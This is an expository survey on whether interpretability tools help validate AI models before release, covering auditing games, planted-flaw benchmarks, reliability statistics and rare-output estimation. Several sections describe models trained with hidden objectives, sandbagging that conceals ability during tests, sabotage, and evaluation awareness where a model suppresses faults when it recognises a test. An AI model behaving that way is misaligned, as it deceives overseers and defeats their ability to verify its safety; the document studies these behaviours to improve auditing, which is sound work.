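# Whether interpretability improves deployment validation and the discovery of failures

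## What is claimed, and how can the claim be tested?

Before developers release an AI model, they validate it by gathering evidence that it will behave acceptably in its intended use. A bank with a new model for screening loan applications runs it on old applications and counts the errors. A company with a new chatbot tries thousands of ordinary and hostile prompts on it. Both are looking for failures, which here means behaviour in use that violates the developer's or user's requirements, whether or not anyone foresaw it.

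In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that nobody can completely test a system built for a complex task, because nobody can list every scenario in which it may fail. They distinguished this problem from ordinary uncertainty, such as the error from a small sample. A tester can quantify that error, but test results don't show which scenarios the test plan left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that explanations are one way to make such gaps visible. They also granted that some systems need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because real use has already validated those systems well enough.

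Interpretability is a set of methods for understanding how a model produces its outputs, either by designing the model so that people can follow how it works or by analysing it after training. Most of the models discussed here are neural networks. Training sets a network's weights, which can number in the billions and stay the same from one input to the next. When the network processes an input, it computes other numbers, called activations, and uses them to produce its output. Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods read or change its weights or activations. A tester can use a white-box method without learning how the model works, for example by retraining it slightly to bring out a hidden ability.

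In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. They organise the survey around whether understanding models makes them safer. Validation before release is one place to test this.

### The tools

Readable models are the simplest case. A person can follow every step of a scorecard, which adds up points, or a decision tree, which applies a short series of tests. A concept bottleneck model is a compromise. Its network first predicts concepts that experts have named, such as a bone spur on a knee X-ray, and then reaches its answer using only those concepts.

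The other methods work on a network after training. Feature attribution scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a field on a form) for its influence on the output, often by calculating how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one kind of information, such as whether a statement is false. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits activations into a few features from a large dictionary. People can then try to label these features. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model runs, so researchers can see how the output changes.

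The newest tools produce text. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models, one that turns an activation into a written description and one that rebuilds the activation from that description alone. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave these tools to an AI agent. The agent could pick a stretch of a conversation and ask the oracle anything about it. It could also choose up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and receive, for each one, either a description of the activation or the 15 most active autoencoder features with their labels.

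All of these methods can produce an explanation that reads well but is wrong. An explanation's faithfulness is how accurately it describes what the model computes.

### Two claims

People who say that interpretability would improve validation may mean that someone who understands how a model works needs fewer tests before trusting it (the efficiency claim). Or they may mean that this understanding reveals failures before they occur, including failures that no test was designed to find (the discovery claim).

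Interpretability can reduce testing or reveal failures without doing both, as a lender's loan model shows. Suppose the model is a scorecard that adds points for income, debts and years in work. An analyst can see from the card that a higher income never lowers the score, and can drop every test case meant to check that. The lender runs fewer tests but has discovered no failures, and the card contains nothing about the recession that will make its points wrong next year. Now suppose the model is a neural network, and feature attribution shows that it relies heavily on the hour at which an applicant submitted the form, because a fraud ring in the training data worked at night. The lender has found a failure that nobody had thought to test for. But the finding covers only one dependence in one network, so the lender still runs every planned test and adds another set with the submission times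 shuffled.

The claim that interpretability reduces the computation needed for validation is best supported for readable models. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) proposes assessing safety by maximum deviation, which is the largest difference, over all permitted inputs, between a model's output and that of a reference model people already trust. Readable structure makes this easier to compute. For example, a model might add up separate contributions from ten inputs, each with ten possible values, and the reference model might have the same form. Comparing the two on every combination of inputs would take ten billion comparisons. But because the contributions add, the highest and lowest possible differences between the outputs are the sums of the highest and lowest differences for each input. A hundred comparisons therefore give the exact maximum deviation, with no sampling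 error. Nobody has a comparable decomposition for a large language model.

Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019, made an early version of the discovery claim. He argued that interpretability gives a developer a mulligan, or second try. The developer can inspect a model before deployment and, if it has learned a dangerous stand-in for the intended goal, discard it and train another. Olah added the condition that the model must not be actively deceiving the inspection tools. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* makes the more modest claim that inspection could add to external validation as one of several safeguards. This claim is easier to test, because testing it only requires finding out whether a good set of black-box checks improves when someone adds a tool that looks inside the model.

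### Evaluation by mechanism and by behaviour

Two position papers from 2026 start from the complaint that two models can earn identical test scores while one uses sound reasoning and the other a brittle shortcut. One of them, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), argues that interpretability should count as evaluation in its own right if its claims meet three conditions. A claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some intervention could prove it wrong. It must be reproducible, meaning that the same mechanism appears across repeated analyses and on unfamiliar inputs. It must also be predictive, meaning that it states what the model will do in untested conditions.

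The main example is a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with *el doctor*, the masculine form. The translation is valid, since Spanish requires a gender and the English gives none, but the model may have chosen the masculine because the sentence mentions a doctor. Suppose researchers find a neuron that determines which gender the model chooses, and that in the training data every doctor was a man and every man was a doctor. The labels "doctor" and "male" then fit the neuron equally well, but the model is biased only if "doctor" is the right one. If the "doctor" label also holds on sentences unlike the training data, someone inspecting the neuron can detect the bias from a single sentence, whereas a black-box tester would need an evaluation set.

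This example presents the most attractive form of the claim that interpretability saves effort, but it still requires tests that are easy to overlook. To choose between the labels, someone has to run the model on women who are doctors and men who are not. Interpretability saves effort here only if the verified interpretation is then used many times.

Lee and colleagues extend the example to discovery. Even if nobody had ever thought of gender bias in translation, researchers might notice that the features for profession and gender are entangled in the network's activations, and write test sentences that separate the two. In that case, inspecting the activations would give them a better list of things to test.

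The paper scores four families of existing methods against the standard's three conditions. Probing meets the reproducibility condition and gets a "maybe" on the other two. Concept bottleneck models are falsifiable but not predictive. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because their features depend on the data used to train the autoencoder. In one case, a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat data, did not carry over to ordinary web text. Attention maps, which show the parts of an input that a network weights most heavily, fail all three conditions. No family meets all three, so the argument is about what interpretability would be worth if it met the standard. The scores do not cover activation oracles or natural language autoencoders.

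In *Position: Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) propose a way to test AI agents, systems that take long sequences of actions, without examining the model's internals. The problem they address is equifinality, which means that different routes can lead to the same end point. For example, one coding agent might repair a bug properly while another hard-codes the right answers for the cases in the test suite, and both would pass. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of an agent with policy $\pi$ (its rule for choosing actions), and let $\phi(\pi)$ be a property of interest, such as robustness. The score fails to identify the property if two agents have equal $M$ but different $\phi$. A behavioural test is a further measurement $B$, taken from the record of what the agent did, that differs whenever $\phi$ differs. For the coding agents, $B$ could be the size and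 structure of their edits. Cherep, Singh and Maes call on companies to build such tests into their release procedures. They regard interpretability as complementary, but caution that findings about internal mechanisms are hard to turn into descriptions of behaviour that hold across environments.

A difference in mechanism is a failure only if it affects behaviour on some input, and a tester who tried that input would catch it without interpretability. The open question is whether examining a model's internals leads people to such inputs sooner, or with less effort, than a well-designed behavioural search. Cherep and colleagues therefore set a higher standard for interpretability, because it should be compared with a careful behavioural test rather than a benchmark score.

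### Four kinds of study

The simplest experiment is a planted-flaw test, in which researchers deliberately put a fault or hidden behaviour into a model, so that they know the right answer, and check whether a tool reveals it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models for *AuditBench*. They used two methods to train in each of 14 behaviours, including flattery and a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then two kinds of further training to stop the models from disclosing it. Having this many known answers lets researchers score a tool exactly and repeat the test as often as they like.

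A weakness of tests that use planted flaws is that the result may depend as much on how the researchers trained the flaw in as on the tool being tested. *How to train your model organism* (2026) examined language models with planted biases on clinical questions and measured how often each model's written reasoning openly used the bias. That rate had a correlation of 0.79 with the success of black-box audits. Karvonen and colleagues add that nobody knows whether success on implanted behaviours transfers to behaviours that arise by themselves.

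In an auditing game, auditors try to find a planted flaw without being told what it is. Evan Hubinger, posting as evhub, described the idea in November 2019 as a practice of Olah's team, in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. One researcher alters an image classifier, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher receives only the altered network and must work out the change with interpretability tools, without looking at any misclassified pictures. Olah wanted evidence that the tools catch problems reliably rather than by chance.

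Under that rule, the auditor could not look at the model's errors, and so could not show that transparency tools work better than looking at errors. Hubinger changed the rule in August 2021 in *Automating Auditing*, which lets the auditor run the model on any input, so that the usefulness of the tools would be tested rather than assumed. The proposal also moved the game to language models and gave it three players. A judge writes a specification of how the model should behave. An attacker secretly modifies the model to violate the specification, aiming for the worst violation likely to go unnoticed. The auditor, who can see the model's internals but not its training data or the original model, describes what is wrong, and the judge scores the description. In one of the proposal's examples, the attacker trains a model on wrong capital cities, and the auditor finds the errors by examining the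 network's stored associations. In another, the attacker makes a model politically one-sided, and the auditor, using simple prompts, notices only that it talks about politics too often, which earns a middling-to-low score. The proposal's longer-term aim was to replace the human auditor with a trained model.

Anthropic later ran a version of the game in which four teams of researchers investigated a language model that it had trained to have a hidden objective. Auditing games resemble a real auditor's work more closely than planted-flaw tests do, because in a game a tool helps only if somebody can use it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced output that pointed to the hidden behaviour but did little to help the automated investigator that received it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. A game still uses a planted flaw, however, and its auditors know that they are playing,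 which primes them to search in a way that a routine check before release may not.

In a third design, people or programs predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. For *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by applying hidden rules to ten named fields, such as whether a request came from an authorised user. A predictor sees ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and forecasts its decisions on 90 further inputs. Karvonen and colleagues searched real conversations for odd behaviour that nobody had planted, then edited the prompts to see what changed it. In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a small programming function in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.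 The predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. An edit counts as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 or less.

Prediction studies come closest to testing whether interpretability helps discover failures, since an explanation that cannot predict a model's behaviour is unlikely to help anyone anticipate failures. They still do not test this fully. As Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge, anyone with access to the model could run the edited prompt and see the result, so good predictions have no direct practical value. The behaviours in their study also came from a black-box search, so the study measures how well tools explain odd behaviour that has already been found.

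Unlike the experiments, records of real releases involve actual models, real deadlines and failures that nobody planted. But there is no complete list of a released model's problems to check an audit against, and the audit's own findings cannot show what it missed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes this as a major challenge in Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4. Developers also don't normally release the same model both with and without inspection, so there is usually no direct comparison.

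In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind, lighter version of Anthropic's release audit on three models trained to sabotage the company's work and two harmless ones. The audit sorted the five models successfully using about 2,100 transcripts of their behaviour, which is evidence for a black-box procedure. The saboteurs did not try to hide, however. The paper lists concealment as future work, along with evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so).

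### What a fair comparison needs

The number to look for in any of these studies is uplift: how much better an auditor does with a tool than without it, all else equal. Much depends on how good the auditor without the tool was allowed to be. Zhong and colleagues describe a trap that they call the elicitation confounder. If someone could have found the planted rule just by asking the model about it, a white-box tool may appear to work only because the study never tried asking. They give the point a mathematical form:

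$$\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^{*}(D,V)\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

Here $D$ is the record of questions and answers, $V$ is the model's own explanation of itself, $W$ is the tool's output, $X$ is a new input and $Y$ is the model's decision on it. $\mathrm{Acc}^{*}$ is the best accuracy any predictor could reach with the listed information. The term $I$ measures how much information $W$ adds about $Y$ when $D$, $V$ and $X$ are already known. If the model has explained its rule truthfully, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool gives no uplift. If the tool adds 0.02 nats, or about 0.03 bits, accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. To separate these cases, the researchers trained some models to explain their rule correctly, some to give no explanation and some to give a false explanation confidently.

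Comparisons between auditors with and without interpretability tools should also account for cost. In *How to train your model organism*, consulting an interpretability tool uses two turns of the auditor's limited budget, which leaves fewer turns for questioning. Sheshadri and colleagues let their investigator write 25,000 tokens whichever tool it has, but they don't count the tool's output. This keeps the investigator's effort equal but leaves out the cost of building and running the tool. For a developer deciding how to spend a validation budget, the right comparison gives the black-box auditor the same total budget, including the money that would have gone to the tool.

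A test also needs to measure false alarms, because an auditor who declares every model faulty will never miss a fault. In *AuditBench*, every model carries a hidden behaviour and the investigator submits ten guesses, any one of which can count as a success, so there is no penalty for wrong guesses. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) penalised false alarms. Its attackers mixed clean models with sandbagging models, which conceal ability during a test. They could also give the clean models harmless quirks, such as switching languages or piling up double negatives, to attract suspicion. To win outright, the auditors had to put at least 90% credence on every sandbagger and no more than 50% on any clean model.

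It is important to include clean models when testing a tool for use before a release, because false alarms can outnumber correct ones when faults are rare. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have a serious hidden fault, and a tool flags 90% of the faulty models and 20% of the clean ones. It will raise about 4.5 correct alarms and 19 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in five is real, even though a study of only faulty models would have reported 90% success.

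Even a well-designed study can be too small. Imagine that 20 auditors work with a tool and 20 without it, and that 12 of the first group and 9 of the second find the flaw. The success rates are 60% and 45%, an uplift of 15 points. The standard error of that difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.60\times0.40}{20}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{20}}\approx0.156$$

and 1.96 standard errors either side give a 95% interval from about −16 to +46 points. A tool that makes auditors worse fits these results, and so does one that doubles their success rate. With the same percentages, each group would need about 85 auditors before the interval cleared zero, and about 170 to give a study four chances in five of detecting a true uplift of that size.

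No auditing game with human teams has come near such numbers. An auditor who has learned the answer cannot audit the same model again, and in the final game in Taylor and colleagues, the auditors had 240 person-hours for five models. The researchers state that they can offer no statistical guarantees, since they had only ten models over two games and one team of auditors. Automated investigators make more trials possible. Sheshadri and colleagues ran theirs 16 times on each of 56 models with each tool, for a total of 896 attempts per tool. However, those attempts are not 896 independent pieces of evidence, because they all concern the same 14 behaviours.

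## How many tests does a release need, and what could inspection save?

A chatbot that fails on average once in 10,000 prompts will usually get through a test of 3,000 prompts without failing. A test with no failures therefore doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put an upper limit on the rate, which depends on the number of prompts tested.

### The rule of three

Let $p$ be the probability that a model fails on a randomly chosen input. If each test is an independent draw from the inputs that the model will meet in use, the probability of $n$ passes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

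$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation uses $\ln(1-p)\approx-p$, which is accurate when $p$ is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean prompts, the tester can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 prompts. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out only risks above about 3%.

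Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to autonomous cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report. In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them about 275 million miles ($3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$) without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

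The figure of 275 million miles is a best case, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20%, the developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Test driving can settle whether the cars crash too often much sooner, because crashes are far more common than deaths. Human drivers report 190 crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million miles without a crash would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate, and the fleet could drive that far in a month.

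### Why testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 reached a similar conclusion about software in aircraft and other life-critical systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system required to have no more than a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in $10^{10}$ hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies in parallel would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

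Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two ways to reduce testing. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

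The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Confirming independence at the very low failure rates required would take as much testing as measuring the whole system directly. Butler and Finelli described the multi-version approach as looking inside the black box, since the calculation uses the system's structure. Interpretability faces the same difficulty, because knowledge of a model's structure saves tests only if somebody can establish that knowledge with less work than testing would take.

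Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief with data. They showed that if an observer with no prior knowledge sees a program run for $t_0$ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another $t$ hours without failing is $t_0/(t_0+t)$. A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. Someone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to observe a billion first, or start with a strong prior belief. In one of their examples, an observer who wants even odds of a million hours but can test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in those odds before testing.

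Littlewood and Strigini considered whether such a belief could come from a developer's track record, but ten successes in ten projects give only an 11 in 12 chance that the next project will succeed, again starting from ignorance. They also considered mathematical proof, which applies to a formal description of the product and can't guarantee that the description matches the world. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though in their judgement not nearly enough for the most demanding requirements. They later noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that this raised other doubts, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the procedure that marks each output right or wrong can be trusted.

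Regulators do certify airliners, of course, and the safety record suggests that they are right to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, explain this by the confidence that certifiers have before testing begins. If they are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, or very few, the tests only have to deal with the remaining 5%. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, had earlier put the idea into a formula. Let $q$ be the probability that the software has no fault at all, and $p$ the probability of failure on each flight if it has one. The probability of surviving $n$ flights is

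$$q+(1-q)(1-p)^n$$

Only the second term shrinks as flights accumulate. Software that is fault-free with probability 0.99 has at least a 99% chance of never failing, however long the fleet flies. On this account, reviews of requirements and code are valuable even when they find nothing, because they raise $q$. Rushby and his co-authors offered this as a theory of how certification works, and proposed asking certifiers what values of $q$ they would defend.

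The theory also explains how about a thousand test flights can be enough for an aircraft type that may eventually fly a hundred million times. Certifiers need to be confident only about the first six months of service, when the fleet is small. Flights in those months then provide evidence about the next six.

### What a clean inspection is worth

Inspecting a neural network's internals could, in principle, raise confidence as code review does. The calculation below uses invented error rates to illustrate how much testing inspection might replace.

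Suppose a model either has a particular fault or does not. If it has the fault, each test fails with probability $p$; otherwise every test passes. Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, work with a similar quantity called testability, which measures how likely a faulty program is to fail when somebody tests it. The inspection's sensitivity is the proportion of faulty models that it flags, and its specificity is the proportion of sound models that it clears. How strongly a clean result favours "no fault" depends on how much more often sound models get one than faulty models do:

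$$L=\frac{\text{specificity}}{1-\text{sensitivity}}$$

This is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' theorem, a clean inspection divides the odds of a fault by $L$, and each passed test multiplies them by $1-p$. After both,

$$\text{odds of a fault}=\frac{\text{prior odds}}{L}\,(1-p)^n\approx\text{prior odds}\times e^{-(\ln L+pn)}$$

The inspection and the tests enter the exponent as a sum, so a clean inspection does the same work as about $\ln(L)/p$ passed tests.

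If a fault causes one failure in a thousand tests, a developer who starts at even odds that the fault is present needs 4,593 passes to reduce its probability to 1%, or odds of 1/99. If an inspection with sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 comes back clean before testing, $L$ is 9, the odds fall to 1/9, and the developer needs only 2,397 passes. If the sensitivity is 0.5 instead, $L$ is 1.8 and the inspection saves about 588 tests.

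These savings depend on a clean result, but the better inspection raises a false alarm on one sound model in ten. If nobody could resolve the alarm another way, that model would need 6,789 passes to reach the 1% target. On average, sound models would need about 2,840 passes with this inspection, so the expected saving is about 1,750 tests rather than 2,200.

The number of tests needed also depends on how likely the developer thinks the fault is at the start. A developer who puts the probability at 5% needs 1,650 passes without an inspection but none after a clean one, because the clean inspection alone lowers the probability to about 0.6%. That developer could drop the tests for this fault, but the release decision would then depend heavily on the inspection's assumed error rates.

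Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) made a calculation of this kind for the autonomous cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They considered an assessor who was 90% confident, before any road testing, that the cars' fatality rate was no more than a hundredth of the human rate. Under the most pessimistic prior consistent with that belief, the assessor needed 69 million fatality-free miles instead of 275 million. An assessor with only 10% confidence needed 476 million. Moving from 10% to 90% confidence multiplies the odds by 81, and here it reduces the required mileage by about 407 million miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come partly from simple safety subsystems that stop the car without using machine learning, because engineers can verify those by conventional methods. They note that engineers still can't prove that the design of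 the learned parts is correct.

Inspection helps most when failures are rare. If the fault causes one failure in a million tests, a clean inspection with an $L$ of 9 provides as much evidence as about 2.2 million passes. This still saves a little under half of the tests, but few developers could run the 4.6 million they would otherwise need. If a developer can run only 10,000 tests, passing them all would lower the probability of a fault from 50% to 49.75%, whereas a clean inspection would lower it to 10%.

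If a test costs one cent to run and mark, the clean inspection saves about $22 in the one-in-a-thousand case and $22,000 in the one-in-a-million case. The auditors in the last of the sandbagging games described earlier spent 48 person-hours on each model. That much work would cost more than it saves for the common fault, but might be worthwhile for the rare one. Even then, a clean inspection would leave a 10% chance of a fault. To get from even odds to 1% by inspection alone, the developer would need an $L$ of 99, which at a specificity of 0.9 means missing fewer than one faulty model in a hundred.

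### What the calculation assumes

All of this assumes that the tests resemble deployment. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that a long run of successes may mean only that every input was easy. A thousand rewordings of one prompt are closer to one test than to a thousand independent ones.

Changing the model after testing also makes the old results less useful. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, version A of a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, and an assessor is 99% confident that version B is no more dangerous. Version B still needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, far more than version A needed, because the strong prior belief was about version A. Developers who adjust a language model after its last round of tests also have to judge how much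 the old results still count.

Someone also has to recognise failures and record them in enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether a car should intervene in a dangerous situation. This software can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing the danger. The paper found that when a log omits the type of each failure, an assessor may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the log cautiously.

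These figures also assume that the model behaves the same way under test as in use, which may not hold if the model has evaluation awareness. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and suppresses the fault in those. A failure rate of one in a thousand in deployment becomes one in ten thousand under test, and the developer needs about 46,000 passes instead of 4,593. If the model recognises every test and suppresses the fault each time, passes give no evidence about the fault, however many there are. A clean inspection would then be far stronger evidence than any amount of testing, but only if the model does not also mislead the inspection. Olah attached the same condition to his argument for a second try.

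An inspection saves tests only if it covers the fault in question. A tool that looks for sabotage will flag models with a mistake about drug doses only as often as it flags sound ones, so its sensitivity to the mistake equals its false-alarm rate, $L$ is 1, and a clean result is worth no tests. Partial coverage reduces the value of a clean result. Suppose a tool has a specificity of 0.9 and catches 90% of the faults it was built for, but those are only half of the faults the model is likely to have. Its overall sensitivity is then 0.5, counting false alarms on the other half, which makes it the inspection worth 588 tests.

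Inspection and testing may also miss some of the same faults. Littlewood and Strigini attributed the joint failures of separately written programs partly to inputs that are hard for every version. Similarly, a fault that stays dormant on nearly all inputs is hard to catch by testing, and someone reading activations on those inputs may find no trace of it either. The calculation for the one-in-a-million fault kept $L$ at 9, but a tool's sensitivity could easily fall as faults become rarer, which would make inspection less valuable in the cases where it could otherwise help most.

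Finally, the developer must know the inspection's error rates. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Researchers can measure error rates for interpretability tools on models with planted flaws, but the samples are small. If a tool flags 18 of 20 such models, its estimated sensitivity is 0.9, with a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.99. With specificity fixed at 0.9 and $p$ at 0.001, a clean result could then be worth between about 1,000 and 4,300 tests. The rule of three also applies to inspections. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than one faulty model in a hundred, researchers would have to run it without a miss on about 300 faulty models, more than five times as many as *AuditBench* contains.

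## Can analysis of a model's internals forecast failure rates more cheaply than running it?

Some researchers want to estimate directly how often a model's faults would appear in use, including when the rate is too low for ordinary testing to measure. An inspection that only flags or clears a model does not provide this estimate.

The ordinary way to estimate a model's failure rate is random sampling, which means running the model on $n$ randomly chosen inputs and dividing the number of failures by $n$. If the failure probability is $p$, the first failure takes $1/p$ runs on average, and a single failure gives a poor estimate. Reducing the typical error to 10% of $p$ takes about $100/p$ runs, or 100 million for a one-in-a-million failure.

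Knowing the model's structure could in principle reduce the number of runs needed. The Alignment Research Center's 2025 post *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only when three independent conditions hold together, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then $10^{-18}$. Estimating this by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs, but someone who knows the structure can estimate each condition separately with about three million runs in total. This saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. An analyst would have to establish that from the model's internals, because testing for independence is no easier here than it was for the multi-version software that Butler and Finelli examined.

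### Rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several ways to estimate how often a model would output a particular unlikely token. They used three small transformers (the kind of network behind chatbots) with one, two and four layers. Each model takes a string of tokens and outputs the token it scores highest. The inputs came from eight artificial distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or jumbled Python code ending in a colon.

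Wu and Hilton ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to get the true probabilities. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, and allowed each estimation method $2^{16}$ runs (65,536). Ordinary sampling would rarely produce a target token in that many runs.

One family of methods was importance sampling, in which the tester draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the failure more common, and then corrects for having done so. If $P$ is the real input distribution and $Q$ the altered one,

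$$\Pr_{x\sim P}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{failure on }x]\right]$$

For example, suppose a model fails exactly when the input contains a certain word, which appears in one input in a million. A tester who puts the word into half of the inputs sees about 500 failures in 1,000 runs. Each failure is weighted by $10^{-6}/0.5$, or two millionths, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million. The difficulty is finding a good $Q$. Wu and Hilton used gradients, which estimate how changing each input token would affect the target token's score. One version adjusted each position separately. The other took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could find combinations of tokens that matter together. The first did better on the smaller models, and the second on the larger ones.

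The other family was activation extrapolation, which does not require finding a failing input. Its main version records the model's activations just before the output layer on a set of ordinary inputs. It splits each activation into two parts, one along a direction that favours the target token and the other containing the rest, chosen so that the parts are uncorrelated. It then treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part. From 65,536 real activations this gives 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

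Importance sampling performed best, followed by the pairing method. The bell curve was barely better than giving the same best guess for every token, which is how Wu and Hilton represented ordinary sampling. Analysis of internals therefore beat sampling, but the best methods used gradients to search for inputs that cause the failure, as an automated attack would, and did not rely on an explanation of how the model works.

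Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because a search for inputs that produce a given output can fail completely. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but anyone who knows that the outputs behave like random numbers can state that hash's probability without finding one. A search could similarly fail to find a hidden behaviour that only a secret password triggers.

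The methods also had an advantage in this comparison that they would lack in real use. Many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a developer would not have those probabilities. They replaced the scoring rule with one that accepts zeros and added a new method that works on activations. This method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. At each step, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies slightly while keeping them similar to ordinary activations. The estimate is the product of the proportions kept at each step.

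When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the new method beat the strongest earlier one on the same kind of small transformer with one and four layers, and roughly tied it with two layers. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the pairing method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

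### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Estimates like these come without a guarantee. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues tried to obtain one by using an explanation of a model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Their models were one-layer transformers that output the largest of $K$ numbers.

The simplest way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy, but it takes 16.8 million runs even for inputs of just four numbers between 0 and 63. If researchers have found that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output, a program can check these two steps separately. For the first, it checks that the model attends more to the larger number in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, by a wide enough margin. A second set of checks covers the copying.

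The shorter proof guarantees a lower accuracy than the model actually has, because the program must assume the worst result that each skipped calculation could produce. Understanding the model reduces this loss by showing which calculations the program can safely skip. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding does shorten proofs, and that more faithful explanations give tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats the method as a way to grade explanations found by other means, since an explanation that merely reads well will produce a long proof or a weak bound.

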